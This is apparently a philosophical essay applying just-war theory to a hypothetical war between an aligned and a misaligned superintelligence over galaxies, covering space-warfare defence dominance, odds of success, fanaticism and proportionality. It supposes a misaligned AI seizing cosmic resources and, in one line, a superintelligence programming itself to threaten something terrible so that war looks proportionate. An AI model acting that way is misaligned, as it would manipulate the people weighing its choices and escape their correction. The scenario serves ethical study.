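*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), is the most detailed attempt to work out who would win at the largest scale. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a single civilisation that can use the energy of all its stars. The two civilisations are about equally rich, have invented everything useful there is to invent, and cannot break the known laws of physics. Millidge says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics, and he leaves out diplomacy, espionage and hacking.

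Suppose Andromeda attacks with its fastest weapon, a laser. It has surrounded each star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that catches most of the star's light, and it can combine the output of many spheres into beams with a total power of about 10³⁵ watts. The defender gets no warning, because nothing can outrun the light. But Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the information Andromeda aims with is 5 million years old when the beam hits. Astronomers can predict where a star will be after that long, but a habitat that changes course at random every few thousand years could be almost anywhere.

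Projectiles travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light need no explosives, and they can correct their aim on the way. They can survey the Milky Way during the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight and pick their targets then. Because they are slower than light, a defender that sees the launch has up to about 280,000 years to get ready, or about 25,000 if they travel at 0.99 of the speed of light. The defender can stop a projectile without destroying it. A laser only has to blind its sensors and burn off a little of its surface, because space is so empty that a slight push will send it past everything. The defender's aim also improves as the projectile gets closer.

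An invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives, so it must carry its braking fuel the whole way. While it brakes, its exhaust points at the defender and shines for thousands of years. The invaders then have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy where the defender took all the convenient material long ago. Millidge expects an attacker to try invading only after a long bombardment, and to use small probes that can copy themselves. If some survive and build lasers inside the galaxy, distance no longer protects the defender.

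Millidge concludes that such a war is defence-dominant, meaning that attacking takes much more resources than defending. The attacker has to send energy or matter across an immense distance and work from old information, while the defender has its factories and sensors close by. Even a victorious attacker would probably have used more resources than the ruined galaxy was worth. A misaligned side that wanted galaxies only as raw material for paperclips would therefore do better not to attack, though one that hated its neighbour might go on bombarding it indefinitely.

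All this assumes that the defender has prepared. It has to take its stars apart for fuel and spread out over billions of moving habitats, until attacking it is "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Preparation requires large sacrifices, partly because the fastest minds need dense clusters of computers, which are easy targets. A civilisation that leaves its industry around its stars could lose most of it in the first strike. A young one, with a few planets and perhaps its first Dyson sphere, could lose everything, because an attacker that can see a planet can predict its orbit.

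The defender's advantage comes mostly from distance, so it shrinks when the two sides share a galaxy. The attacker can aim a laser using information that is years or centuries old instead of millions of years old. Projectiles give less warning and are harder to pick out among other moving objects. Millidge thinks the defender still has a small advantage. Even that may disappear around a single planet, because satellites follow predictable orbits and a small piece of debris can wreck one.

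### How far to trust the analysis

Some of Millidge's numbers are wrong. He writes that the laser could vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds. He puts the energy needed to pull the Earth apart at about 10³² joules, so by his own figures the time is

10³² ÷ 10³⁵ = 0.001 seconds,

which is a hundred times longer. This makes no difference to anyone standing on the Earth. But Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who recorded a video version in March 2026, also says "a few microseconds", so his retelling is no independent check.

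The size of the laser is a more important problem. An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, correctly objects that light spreads out as it travels, so the equipment Millidge describes, thousands of kilometres across, couldn't focus on a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. But the critique says the array must be at least 10¹⁴ metres wide, which seems much too large. For visible light, the standard formula gives about 10¹¹ metres, a little less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A civilisation that can surround a star with collectors could probably build an array that wide.

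The critique also objects that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take a large amount of energy, about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating that projectile to 0.9 of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. So the objection supports Millidge, and the critique also predicts that the defender would win.

A commenter on Wiblin's version also suggested that an attacker might hide its projectiles, or brake with a light sail that has no bright exhaust. On concealment, Millidge argues that even a cold, dark object stands out in intergalactic space because it is bigger and far faster than the dust there. The defender can also spread clouds of dust in the object's path to damage it and light it up. He admits that this doesn't guarantee detection.

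The same commenter asked about an attacker with a much stronger industry, perhaps a billion years ahead, that sends more projectiles than anyone can stop. This is a better objection, because Millidge assumes that the two sides are about equal. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a post on space governance, makes the related point that physics probably favours the defender, but the advantage is a ratio whose size is hard to determine.

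The ratio matters a great deal. Suppose taking a defended region uses up k times the resources in it. After the theft each side holds 0.5 of all resources, and retaking the stolen 0.1 would use up 0.1k. That is 0.2 if k is 2, and everything the aligned side owns if k is 5. But an attacker with 0.95 could overwhelm a defender with 0.05 even if k were 10, and still have almost half of all resources left. Defence-dominance therefore protects the aligned side only as long as that side doesn't fall too far behind.

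Unknown physics could overturn this analysis. Wiblin's commenter mentions wormholes, which would let an attacker send reinforcements instantly. If a rival can set off a chain reaction in empty space that destroys whatever it reaches, and is willing to do so, no arrangement of habitats will protect anyone.

### Late wars and early wars

If Millidge is even roughly right, a late war of conquest fails the test. Suppose the two sides hold 0.6 and 0.4 and have fortified their galaxies, and the aligned side attacks to get the rest. It has a 5 percent chance of conquering its rival and a 2 percent chance of losing everything. Otherwise the war ends in a stalemate, a possibility that the running example leaves out. If the fighting destroys a fifth of what each side has, a stalemate leaves the aligned side with 0.48. On average it ends up with

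0.05 × 0.8 + 0.93 × 0.48 ≈ 0.49,

when it could have kept 0.6 by doing nothing.

A stronger reason for war wouldn't make success more likely. If the misaligned side has filled its galaxies with suffering minds, the aligned side may have every right to intervene but be unable to. It could kill many of the victims from a distance, but it would have to invade to free them.

The chance of recovering stolen galaxies depends heavily on how soon the attempt is made. New bases have little industry and few places to hide, so they are about as vulnerable as a young civilisation. Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two sides reach at about the same time, and a prompt attempt at recovery might succeed in the same way. After a million years of fortification, the thief has the defender's advantage, which goes to whoever holds a galaxy, regardless of how they acquired it.

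Defence usually passes the test, at least for a side that has scattered and armed itself in time. A defender succeeds if it keeps what it has, which defence-dominance makes likely. This also weakens the argument for striking first, since a side that can hold its galaxies has less to fear from waiting.

Early war is the hard case, because the period in which one side can still dislodge the other may be short and may come soon after the first superintelligence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the Sun's total output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it. MacAskill says only that defence-dominance could last, and the advantage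 that castles and trenches gave defenders was temporary.

During that early period each side occupies a few planets at most, and a surprise attack could end the war. The running example, with p at 0.7 and a winner who takes everything, fits this situation much better than a war between galaxies. Most people would call a 70 percent chance reasonable, but if the aligned side loses, it may lose everyone in its care, because they all live on planets that the enemy can hit. The test doesn't account for the severity of that loss, because it considers only the chance of winning.

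Eliminating the rival is harder than defeating it, even early on, because a single self-copying probe that escapes can rebuild it somewhere else. If the misaligned side has launched 100 probes and the aligned side has an independent 99 percent chance of catching each one, its chance of catching them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 probes, it is about one in 23,000. The aligned side could be confident of eliminating its rival only if it struck before the first launch, when the rival has done the least to justify a war.

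An aligned side can improve its odds without attacking anyone. *How to make the future better*, a companion to MacAskill's essay, warns that a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could increase its energy supply a billionfold and outgrow the others without military action. An aligned side that stayed on Earth, perhaps because the humans it answers to had no interest in space, could lose this way before any war began. If it expands early and moves some of its people away from planets, it has a much better chance of surviving a later attack.

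### Hopeless resistance

It isn't obvious why the odds of success should matter morally. If a much stronger man corners you and starts to beat you, hitting back may be unwise, but few people would call it wrong. As Lang puts the worry, if resistance must have a good chance of success, then the bigger the bully, the less acceptable it is to resist him. An aggressor could then make resistance wrong by building more weapons.

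The philosopher Daniel Statman set out the puzzle in 2008. Harming an attacker in self-defence is justified because the harm defends someone. If it can't defend anyone, the justification seems to vanish, and a victim who knows she can't stop the attack would have to submit. Blake Hereth illustrates this in *Honorable Survivors* (2022) with a case from Helen Frowe, in which a woman can't prevent a man from raping her but resists anyway and breaks his wrist. Intuitively, she is permitted to do so.

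Statman's solution is that the victim defends her honour by resisting, so her resistance partly succeeds. Hereth cites Joseph Bowen's objection that appealing to honour permits too much harm, and adds a feminist objection that nobody should regard a rape victim as dishonoured in the first place. Statman rejects the feminist objection in a reply, *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense*.

Honour is a weak reason for a war that gets other people killed, whatever it can justify for one person. Hardly anyone thinks the Jews who rose in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943 did wrong, though they had almost no chance of success. But they were risking their own lives, and the Germans would have sent them to Treblinka if they had given up.

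Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, argues that a person may defend herself even when the odds are poor, but that a war needs a reasonable prospect of success because of the nature of political authority and responsibility. She does set a minimum for individuals. In a passage that Husak (2018) quotes in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, she says that someone who doesn't believe his force can fend off the threat "to some extent" can't justify it as self-defence.

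Lang answers his own worry about bullies in a similar way. Soldiers fight because somebody orders them to, and their lives are as precious as anyone else's, so a government shouldn't sacrifice them for nothing. A hopeless defence is also likely to kill many civilians. The aligned side is like a government when it acts for billions of people who will die if it loses. If it were risking only its own machines, and the enemy would take no revenge on anyone else, it would be more like the individual and could resist even with a very small chance of success.

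Other philosophers think the test is only part of proportionality. They would use the chance of success to discount the good a war might do before comparing it with the harm. Suppose two wars would each kill a thousand people. One has a 90 percent chance of saving 10,000 others, and the other has a 0.9 percent chance of saving a million. Each saves 9,000 on average, so on this view they are equally proportionate. A separate test for the chance of success would allow the first war and forbid the second.

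The separate test seems closer to the truth, at least when the people who will die haven't accepted the risk. Whoever orders the second war knows it will almost certainly kill a thousand people and save no one. Still, no fixed minimum chance of success works well. Suppose a hundred inhabited galaxies each face a separate invasion, and each has a 1 percent chance of driving the invaders out. Under a rule requiring at least a 5 percent chance, they would all have to surrender. If they all fight, though, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

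### A one percent chance of nearly everything

Now suppose that p is only 0.01. The misaligned side is about to take everything and will create nothing of value with it, so v is 0. It offers to leave the aligned side and its people one galaxy if they don't resist, and they have good reason to believe the offer. If they fight and lose, they all die. If they win, they get 0.8 of roughly twenty billion galaxies, which is 16 billion. Fighting is therefore worth

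0.01 × 16 billion = 160 million galaxies

on average, and surrender is worth one. Anyone who goes by averages has to choose war. They would also have to choose it if the chance of winning were one in ten billion, since that is still worth 1.6 galaxies.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. Most people take it as a sign that something has gone wrong, but Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting it has even stranger consequences. One of its arguments relies on a series of small trades. Applied to this case, the aligned side starts with its one guaranteed galaxy. In each trade it gives up 1 percent of its remaining chance and gets 5.3 percent more galaxies if it wins. After 458 trades it has a 1 percent chance of nearly 19 billion galaxies. If every trade was an improvement, the final gamble should be better than the guaranteed galaxy. Someone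 who denies this has to find a trade that made things worse, even though it has the same terms as the others, or accept that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a similar series in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, but they don't think any resolution is comfortable. You can accept a reckless theory, on which you should give up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better, or a timid one, on which you may pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

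A moderately cautious aligned side would still fight this war. If value rose only with the square root of the number of galaxies, surrender would be worth 1 and war would be worth 0.01 × √(16 billion), or about 1,265. Surrender is better only if value levels off much sooner. For example, if the first galaxy provided half of all possible value, surrender would be worth 0.5 and war at most 0.01. But a theory like that is timid. If a thousand galaxies provided 99.9 percent of all possible value, a side that had them would turn down a 99.8 percent chance of getting all twenty billion.

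A 1 percent chance of winning is too large for the aligned side to dismiss as negligible, since people rightly wear seat belts against much smaller risks. The stronger objection to this war is that it would probably kill people who already have a galaxy to live in. They would face a 99 percent chance of dying for a 1 percent chance at a future that most of them may never have asked for. On Uniacke's view of political responsibility, a 1 percent chance looks far too low to justify that.

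The answer changes if the misaligned side intends to kill people whether or not they surrender. Fighting then raises their chance of survival from zero to 1 percent, and it would be hard to object to it on their behalf. If the misaligned side offers to spare them but may be lying, the aligned side has to judge how far to trust the offer. Even with a 20 percent chance that the misaligned side would break its word and kill everyone, surrender would still give them an 80 percent chance of living.

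## Proportionality: which goods and harms count

When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for war. But most people think it would have been very wrong for NATO to fight, because that would have risked a global nuclear war. Hurka uses this case in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) to show that a war with a just cause can still fail the proportionality test.

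The proportionality test compares the goods of a war with its harms. The aligned side first has to decide which goods and harms count, and that decision can settle whether the war passes.

### Does a better use of the galaxies count?

Hurka argues that only the goods contained in a war's just causes count in its favour, and he rejects the simplest rule, which is to count everything. He gives the example of a country that has a just cause for war and is also in a recession. Fighting would revive its economy, as the Second World War ended the Depression. Hurka thinks this benefit, though real, can't help to justify killing anybody. Nor can the pleasure of soldiers who are tired of training and eager for combat.

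He puts no such limit on harms. A war gets no credit for reviving the economy, but wrecking the economy counts against it.

Hurka still counts more goods than righting the wrong that started the war. Following McMahan and Robert McKim, he adds what he calls contributing causes, which can't justify a war by themselves but strengthen the case for one that already has a just cause. Disarming an aggressor and deterring future ones are examples. He compares this to criminal sentencing. A court may not imprison someone merely because he is likely to commit a crime, but once he has committed one, it may consider what he is likely to do next.

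In the case of the broken agreement, the aligned side can therefore count recovering the stolen tenth, removing the invasion bases there and discouraging further thefts. Suppose the war would also give it the 0.4 that the misaligned side holds under the agreement. The aligned side would fill those galaxies with flourishing people, whereas the misaligned side would have used them for pointless research. Does that gain count too?

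Hurka's discussion of oil suggests an answer. A country that causes a world recession by shutting off its own oil exports is within its rights, so preventing the recession doesn't count in favour of a war. But suppose that Iraq, when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, had also seized Saudi Arabia and shut down both countries' oil wells. Preventing the economic damage would then have counted, because it would have come from an unjust attack. The 0.4 is like a country's own oil. The misaligned side may be wasting it, but that wrongs nobody, so a better use of those galaxies doesn't count. The stolen tenth is like the Saudi oil, so the aligned side can count whatever good its people would have done with it.

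The answer changes if the misaligned side mistreats minds in its own galaxies. Hurka thinks most people would have rejected a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. But once the Taliban had given other states a just cause for war by harbouring terrorists, the improvement in women's lives counted in the war's favour. Freeing mistreated minds could count in the same way, even if their treatment wasn't bad enough to justify a war on its own.

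The misaligned side may also have been benefiting from the stolen tenth. McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, points out that an aggressor may benefit from achieving its unjust aims, but that this benefit can't offset the harm to its victims. By the same reasoning, when the aligned side takes the galaxies back, it needn't subtract the misaligned side's loss, so the galaxies are worth 0.1 in the calculation even if v is 0.5. Losses to any innocent minds who have since come to live there do count as harms.

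### Who has kept the right not to be harmed?

McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, divides harms into two groups, with a separate test for each. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do to those who are liable to some harm because they are responsible for an unjust threat. For example, if you can avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher, you have to put up with the pinch. Wide proportionality limits harm to everyone else. They keep their right not to be harmed, and only preventing a substantially greater harm can override it.

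In a war between the two superintelligences, the division looks roughly like this:

| Who suffers the harm | Which test applies |
|---|---|
| The misaligned side, if it is responsible for the wrong | Narrow, up to the limit of its liability, and wide beyond that |
| Minds that knowingly operate its weapons | Narrow, depending on how responsible each one is |
| Minds it created that took no part | Wide |
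| Humans and digital minds in the aligned side's care | Wide |
| Third civilisations | Wide |
| Future people | Wide, if their lives count at all |

How much harm the misaligned side is liable to suffer depends on how much unjust harm it would otherwise do and how responsible it is. If it is about to kill billions, it may be liable to be destroyed. If it has only stolen empty galaxies, it may be liable to lose them and its bases there, but not to be destroyed. Liability also depends on the defender's options. McMahan imagines a man charging at someone with a meat cleaver. If the victim has only a flamethrower, the attacker is liable to be killed. If the victim also has a pistol and shoots well, the attacker is liable only to be shot in the leg.

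When the aligned side can't stop its rival without exceeding that limit, McMahan would allow what he calls a combined justification. Liability justifies part of the harm, and the aligned side has to show that the rest is the lesser evil.

The number of people killed can matter even when all of them are enemy soldiers. McMahan notes that Britain killed about 650 Argentine combatants to keep the Falkland Islands, which had 1,800 inhabitants. He allows that those combatants may have been liable to be killed. But he thinks that if victory had required killing another 100,000, it would have been wrong to kill any of them.

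It therefore matters whether the misaligned side is one mind or many. In another of McMahan's cases, a thousand malicious people are each about to press a button. Each button will cause the same victim a barely perceptible pain, but together they will torture him for hours. The only way to save him is to kill all thousand. Several philosophers have told McMahan that this would be permissible. He tentatively disagrees, because each person would add so little to the pain. If he is right, a misaligned side that ran as a trillion copies, each carrying out a trillionth of a theft, might contain nobody who was liable to much harm. It would be strange if a thief could protect itself by dividing the work among copies of itself. That is a reason to treat copies following a single plan as one agent, or to doubt McMahan's intuition, in which he has little confidence.

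#### Harm to bystanders

The wide test is much harder to pass. McMahan thinks an air strike that saves twenty civilians but kills ten others as a side effect is disproportionate, because killing people is worse than allowing others to die. Killing them as a means is worse still. He supposes, with deliberately artificial numbers, that you may kill at most five innocent people as a side effect of saving a hundred. You then couldn't kill five as a means of saving a hundred, or perhaps even three hundred, but you could to save ten thousand. An aligned side that simply subtracted lives lost from lives saved would permit far too much killing. *Proportionality and Necessity* also gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to its benefits.

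Harm to the aligned side's own fighters also counts, if they can suffer. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that a government must count even the psychological damage that fighting does to its soldiers.

Third civilisations are bystanders in the plainest sense. They may lose their homes, or galaxies they would have settled. Rodin, in *Justifying Harm*, explains that a villain harmed in justified defence is owed nothing, but a bystander whose ribs a rescuer bruises is owed an apology or compensation, even if the rescuer acted rightly. The aligned side should therefore include the cost of compensation before it decides to fight. (It could afford to give away a galaxy or two, but that wouldn't help the dead.)

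Other civilisations might also object to a war that never touched them. Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations may have preferences about regions they don't control. He compares us to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment on a train. If the others all want the window open, the traveller has some moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. A wish that nobody burn galaxies would presumably count for less than the loss of a home, but it might still count.

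#### Where McMahan lets other goods in

McMahan agrees with Hurka that a better use of the 0.4 can't justify harming the misaligned side, because a party is liable to be harmed only to prevent or correct wrongs for which it is responsible. The misaligned side does no wrong by wasting what it lawfully holds.

McMahan disagrees about harm to bystanders. Suppose a just war would damage some Americans' businesses but bring much larger economic gains to other Americans. He thinks the gains could justify the damage, even though they have nothing to do with the just cause, but he doubts that they could justify deaths. By this reasoning, putting galaxies to better use would count in a small way. If the misaligned side abandons some extra galaxies as it retreats, the aligned side could weigh that gain against the destruction of empty galaxies in the fighting, but not against the destruction of inhabited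 planets.

The aligned side also couldn't easily justify prolonging the war to increase the gain. Suppose a short campaign would recover the stolen tenth and kill 1,000 bystanders, while a longer one would also conquer the remaining 0.4 and kill 1,500 in total. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that goods outside the just cause can help to justify deaths that the just cause requires anyway, but can't justify additional deaths. McMahan would allow additional deaths if the extra good were enough to justify them on its own, as saving thousands of lives might be. The just cause doesn't require the extra 500 deaths here, so the aligned side would have only the argument from better use to justify them.

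### Harm the rival would do in reply

Much of the harm in a war depends on what the enemy decides to do. McMahan imagines a state, Aggressia, fighting an unjust war against another state, Justitia. Aggressia threatens to destroy the capital of Justitia's closest ally with a nuclear weapon unless Justitia stops fighting. Should Justitia count the millions of deaths from such an attack against continuing the war?

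It might say that the deaths would be Aggressia's responsibility alone. Hurka objects that this reply would abolish the proportionality test. An unjust enemy always acts wrongly by resisting, so every death in the war would be the enemy's responsibility, and NATO could have fought for Czechoslovakia even if it had known that nuclear war would follow. But to McMahan it also seems wrong to treat Aggressia's decision like a storm or an earthquake. He thinks the deaths should count, at a somewhat reduced weight.

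Hurka leaves the question open but describes one compromise that would be useful here. Under it, we are less responsible when the enemy's choice only affects how much damage our act does, but not when the enemy starts a new harmful process. If the aligned side damages a habitat's power supply and the misaligned side neglects to repair it, some of the resulting deaths count for less, but if the misaligned side burns a third civilisation's planets in revenge, those deaths count in full.

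Human shields become a much bigger problem when minds are easy to copy. The misaligned side could run a billion innocent minds on the same machines as its weapons. During the Vietnam War, the theologian Paul Ramsey argued that guerrillas who hid among peasants were responsible for putting them in range. The Geneva Conventions' First Protocol is stricter, since one side's use of shields doesn't release the other from its duties to civilians. If shields keep their full weight, the misaligned side can protect any weapon by creating enough of them. Discounting their weight doesn't solve this, because if each shield counts for half, the misaligned side can make twice as many. But if shields count for nothing, the aligned side may kill any number of innocent minds. The aligned side would do better to look for weapons and tactics that spare them.

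The enemy's likely response can also limit how far a just war may go. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan argues that the risk of nuclear escalation may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all of its just goals. Similarly, an aligned side that had recovered half of the stolen tenth might have to stop there if going further would provoke attacks on inhabited planets.

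### What to compare the war with

Every good or harm of a war is a difference between fighting and doing something else. If the something else is bad enough, almost any war looks proportionate. Suppose the aligned side claims that without a war it would eventually lose everything. Compared with nothing, the 0.56 it can expect in the running example looks excellent. But so does a war that destroys 99 percent of all resources, since

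0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007,

which is still more than zero.

The misaligned side has taken only a tenth, however. If the aligned side does nothing, it has 0.5, and if the two sides restore their agreement, it has 0.6. The same war looks quite different against each of these:

| The war is compared with | Aligned side's share without war | Apparent gain from war |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0 | +0.56 |
| Doing nothing about the theft | 0.5 | +0.06 |
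| The restored 60–40 agreement | 0.6 | −0.04 |

These figures overstate the case for war because they leave out the deaths and count everything the aligned side would win, including galaxies that Hurka's rule excludes.

Philosophers disagree about which alternatives a war should be compared with when judging proportionality. McMahan compares a war with doing nothing and leaves the other alternatives to the separate test of necessity, or last resort. Hurka also starts from doing nothing, but he describes an extended version of proportionality that compares the war with every other way of pursuing the just cause. The disagreement makes little difference to the verdict, since both views require a war to be better than the best available alternative. For the aligned side, that alternative is the restored agreement, if it can get one and rely on it. Total loss is the right comparison only when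 the aligned side can't do better without fighting.

McMahan has a decisive objection to comparing the war with whatever the aligned side would most probably do if it didn't fight. Under that rule, a state that would otherwise commit genocide could call any war proportionate as long as it did less harm than the genocide. A superintelligence could exploit the rule by programming itself to do something terrible unless it goes to war.

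Doing nothing can encourage further theft, and the aligned side may count that risk. Before the 1991 Gulf War, some commentators wanted Iraq to leave Kuwait in return for concessions, perhaps over some disputed islands. Hurka replies that this would have shown other governments that they could gain by invading a neighbour. If ignoring the theft gives the misaligned side an even chance of stealing another tenth, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.45, not 0.5. But the aligned side needs evidence for each further theft it predicts, or it will soon be comparing the war with total loss again.

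The aligned side could also do good by spending its resources on something other than the dispute. McMahan imagines a state that can either fight a war to save 10,000 people or eradicate a disease that would kill 100,000. He finds it at least arguable that the state ought to eradicate the disease, even if the war is necessary and proportionate. Whether resources would do more good elsewhere is a different question from whether the war's harms are excessive, so he thinks just-war theory needs a separate principle for it.

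### People who do not exist yet

The two sides are fighting mostly over room for future people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that there would be room for roughly 10³⁵ human lives if a tenth of the reachable stars had a habitable planet and each planet supported a billion people for a billion years. If the people were digital minds running on efficient computers, there would be room for at least 10⁵⁸. Both figures are estimates of capacity, not predictions that anyone will fill it, and both assume that no other civilisation is already using the space.

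Even the smaller figure far outweighs everything else in the calculation. The stolen tenth of all resources could support 10³⁴ lives, and a war that destroyed a fifth would leave room for 2 × 10³⁴ fewer. About eight billion people are alive today, fewer than one for every 10²⁴ future people the stolen tenth could support.

The harm done by burning an empty galaxy depends largely on whether it harms anyone to prevent the lives that could have begun there. If it doesn't, burning the galaxy does little harm beyond depriving existing people of whatever they would have done with it. But winning the galaxy then does equally little good, and hardly justifies killing anybody. If future lives count as much as present ones, both the harm of burning the galaxy and the good of winning it become enormous.

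The aligned side has to use the same view of future lives when it counts the war's goods and its harms. Suppose that retaking the stolen tenth would burn another twentieth of the total, all of it empty. If future lives count fully, the war saves room for 10³⁴ lives and destroys room for half as many. Someone who wants the war may be tempted to count the lives it makes room for but ignore the burned galaxies because nobody lived there. Someone who opposes it could make the opposite mistake, counting the lives that the burned galaxies could have held but dismissing those that the retaken galaxies could hold as merely possible.

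Hurka's restriction still applies after this correction. He sets no limit on how far in the future a relevant good may lie, so if future lives count at all, those in the stolen tenth count in the war's favour. Lives in any burned galaxy count against the war, whoever owned the galaxy. But lives that the aligned side could create in its rival's lawful 0.4 don't count in the war's favour, for the same reason that a revived economy doesn't.

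On some views, a life that never begins matters, but less than a life cut short. McMahan gives two reasons that could support this, though he has existing people in mind. He gives less weight to improving a life that is already good than to preventing harm, and he thinks killing people is worse than preventing someone else from saving them. In his example, a strike saves twenty civilians and kills ten enemy soldiers who also work as medics and would have saved ten other civilians the next day. He thinks this strike is proportionate, although one that killed ten civilians directly would not be. Burning an empty galaxy resembles killing the medics in that it removes something future lives would have needed. But an ordinary discount makes little difference to numbers as large as Bostrom's. If each future life counted for only a trillionth of a present one, the stolen tenth would still be worth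 10²² present lives.

#### Miserable lives and happy ones

Many people believe that we have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. Couples who decide not to have children don't seem to wrong the happy children they could have had, but it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony. McMahan named this view the Asymmetry in 1981.

Under the Asymmetry, the aligned side can consistently count preventing miserable lives in favour of a war while counting the loss of happy future lives as no harm. A war to stop the misaligned side from creating suffering minds would then be much easier to justify, because destroying any number of empty galaxies would count as almost no harm.

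In its strictest form, the view implausibly implies that it would be better to burn a galaxy than to let the aligned side have it. On Bostrom's smaller estimate, an average galaxy could support about 5 × 10²⁴ lives. Even if the aligned side governed it superbly and only one life in a billion was miserable, there would be 5 × 10¹⁵ miserable lives, and the happy ones would count for nothing against them. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives make up for miserable ones, while still holding that no one has a reason to create happy lives for their own sake. The aligned side's galaxies then count as neutral, and only galaxies where misery outweighs happiness count as bad.

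#### McMahan on nuclear deterrence

Philosophers faced a smaller version of this problem during the Cold War, when people argued about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, objected that the slogan left out other countries and everyone who might live later.

His own argument compared two American policies. Nuclear deterrence made Soviet domination unlikely, but he thought it carried a significant risk of nuclear war, perhaps within thirty years. Giving up nuclear weapons and relying on other defences would make nuclear war less likely and Soviet domination more likely. He argued that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, both for people already alive and for future generations, so it was worth accepting a higher risk of domination to reduce the risk of war, provided that the risk of domination didn't rise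 by significantly more than the risk of war fell. He claimed only that disarmament was better than the existing policy, and left open whether a very small nuclear arsenal might be better still.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka had defended a different rule for such choices. He thought that when you can't put reliable numbers on the possible disasters, you should choose the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster, even if it makes the worst one more likely. Kavka believed this rule favoured deterrence. McMahan replied that it wasn't clear which policy had the lower total risk.

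McMahan gave future generations a central place because nuclear war might cause human extinction. He thought it considerably more important that future people exist than that they escape Soviet rule. Most scientists considered extinction unlikely, but he argued that a large nuclear war would still greatly reduce how many people lived later and how well they lived. He also rejected the argument that, since each of us should be willing to die for our country, we should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction for it. His reason was that a soldier may accept death assuming that others will survive.

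McMahan set out to answer the objection that nothing can be worse for people who never exist. If that were the whole truth, the only reasons to ensure that future generations exist would come from the wishes of the living, such as the desire to have children. His case against deterrence would then depend on the harm to existing people, and would justify accepting only a smaller risk of Soviet domination. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, counts future generations as the largest group of victims of a major nuclear war. They are also bystanders, since nobody can be responsible for a war fought before they were born.

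McMahan's comparison only partly applies to the aligned side, because the Soviet Union would have let future generations live and the misaligned side might not. If it would, even if only in a single galaxy, his reasoning favours accepting its domination over fighting a war that would probably kill everyone. If it would leave nobody alive, its domination would also mean extinction, so his argument gives no reason to submit.

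### If the rival can be harmed

Nobody knows whether the misaligned side would have any welfare. If it doesn't, destroying it wouldn't harm it, so there would be no harm to it to weigh under narrow proportionality. The aligned side would still have to consider the resources lost and any other minds affected.

If the misaligned side does have welfare, the value of recovering the stolen tenth stays the same, because the misaligned side's loss of stolen goods still doesn't count. But the aligned side would have to keep the harm it does to its rival within what the rival is liable to suffer, or justify the excess as the lesser evil. Disarming the rival and leaving it running at home would then be much better than deleting it.

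Counting the rival's enjoyment of its galaxies would also increase the advantage of peace over war. The 60–40 agreement is worth 0.6 + 0.4v and the war 0.56 + 0.24v, so the agreement is better by 0.04 if v is 0 and by 0.08 if that enjoyment raises v to 0.25.

The largest uncertainty is how much welfare the misaligned side could have. A mind spread across a galaxy might have as much to lose as one person, or as much as a trillion people. The aligned side should therefore judge proportionality both with and without its rival's welfare. If the war is proportionate only without that welfare, Lango's burden of proof applies, and before it may fight, the aligned side must show that its rival can't be harmed.

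## Whether destroying vast resources can be proportionate

In the running example, the war destroys a fifth of all reachable resources, or about four billion galaxies if twenty billion are reachable. A worse war might leave almost nothing. Whether so much destruction is excessive depends partly on how and why the two sides cause it.

### Four ways of destroying resources

Both sides use up resources on the war by turning stars into fuel and planets into weapons, and this loss begins before the fighting starts. *Against the Empire* (2008), which disputes the idea that advanced civilisations would build interstellar empires, points out that an arms race sharply reduces how much a civilisation gets out of its resources. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson's "burning of the cosmic commons", a race in which colonists use up most of the resources they find in order to reach the next place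 sooner.

Other resources are lost when one side captures them. An attacker who wants to keep a galaxy has a reason to limit damage to it, as an army does when it needs a port intact.

Denial means destroying resources so that the other side cannot use them. In 1938 the Chinese government broke the dikes of the Yellow River to stop the Japanese army, and the flood and the famine that followed killed several hundred thousand Chinese civilians. The Geneva Conventions' First Protocol forbids armies to destroy the crops and water that civilians live on, but it lets a country defending itself against invasion do so on the part of its own territory it still controls, if military necessity leaves it no choice. By analogy, the aligned side might be allowed to destroy its own empty galaxies in front of an invader, but not galaxies it has just captured and is about to lose.

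Finally, one side can threaten to destroy everything. If the threat works, nothing burns.

How a galaxy is lost matters morally, although the value comparison below doesn't account for it. Damage done while capturing a galaxy is a side effect, whereas denial destroys the galaxy in order to keep it from the enemy. If people live there, denial kills them as a means, which on McMahan's view is harder to justify than killing them as a side effect.

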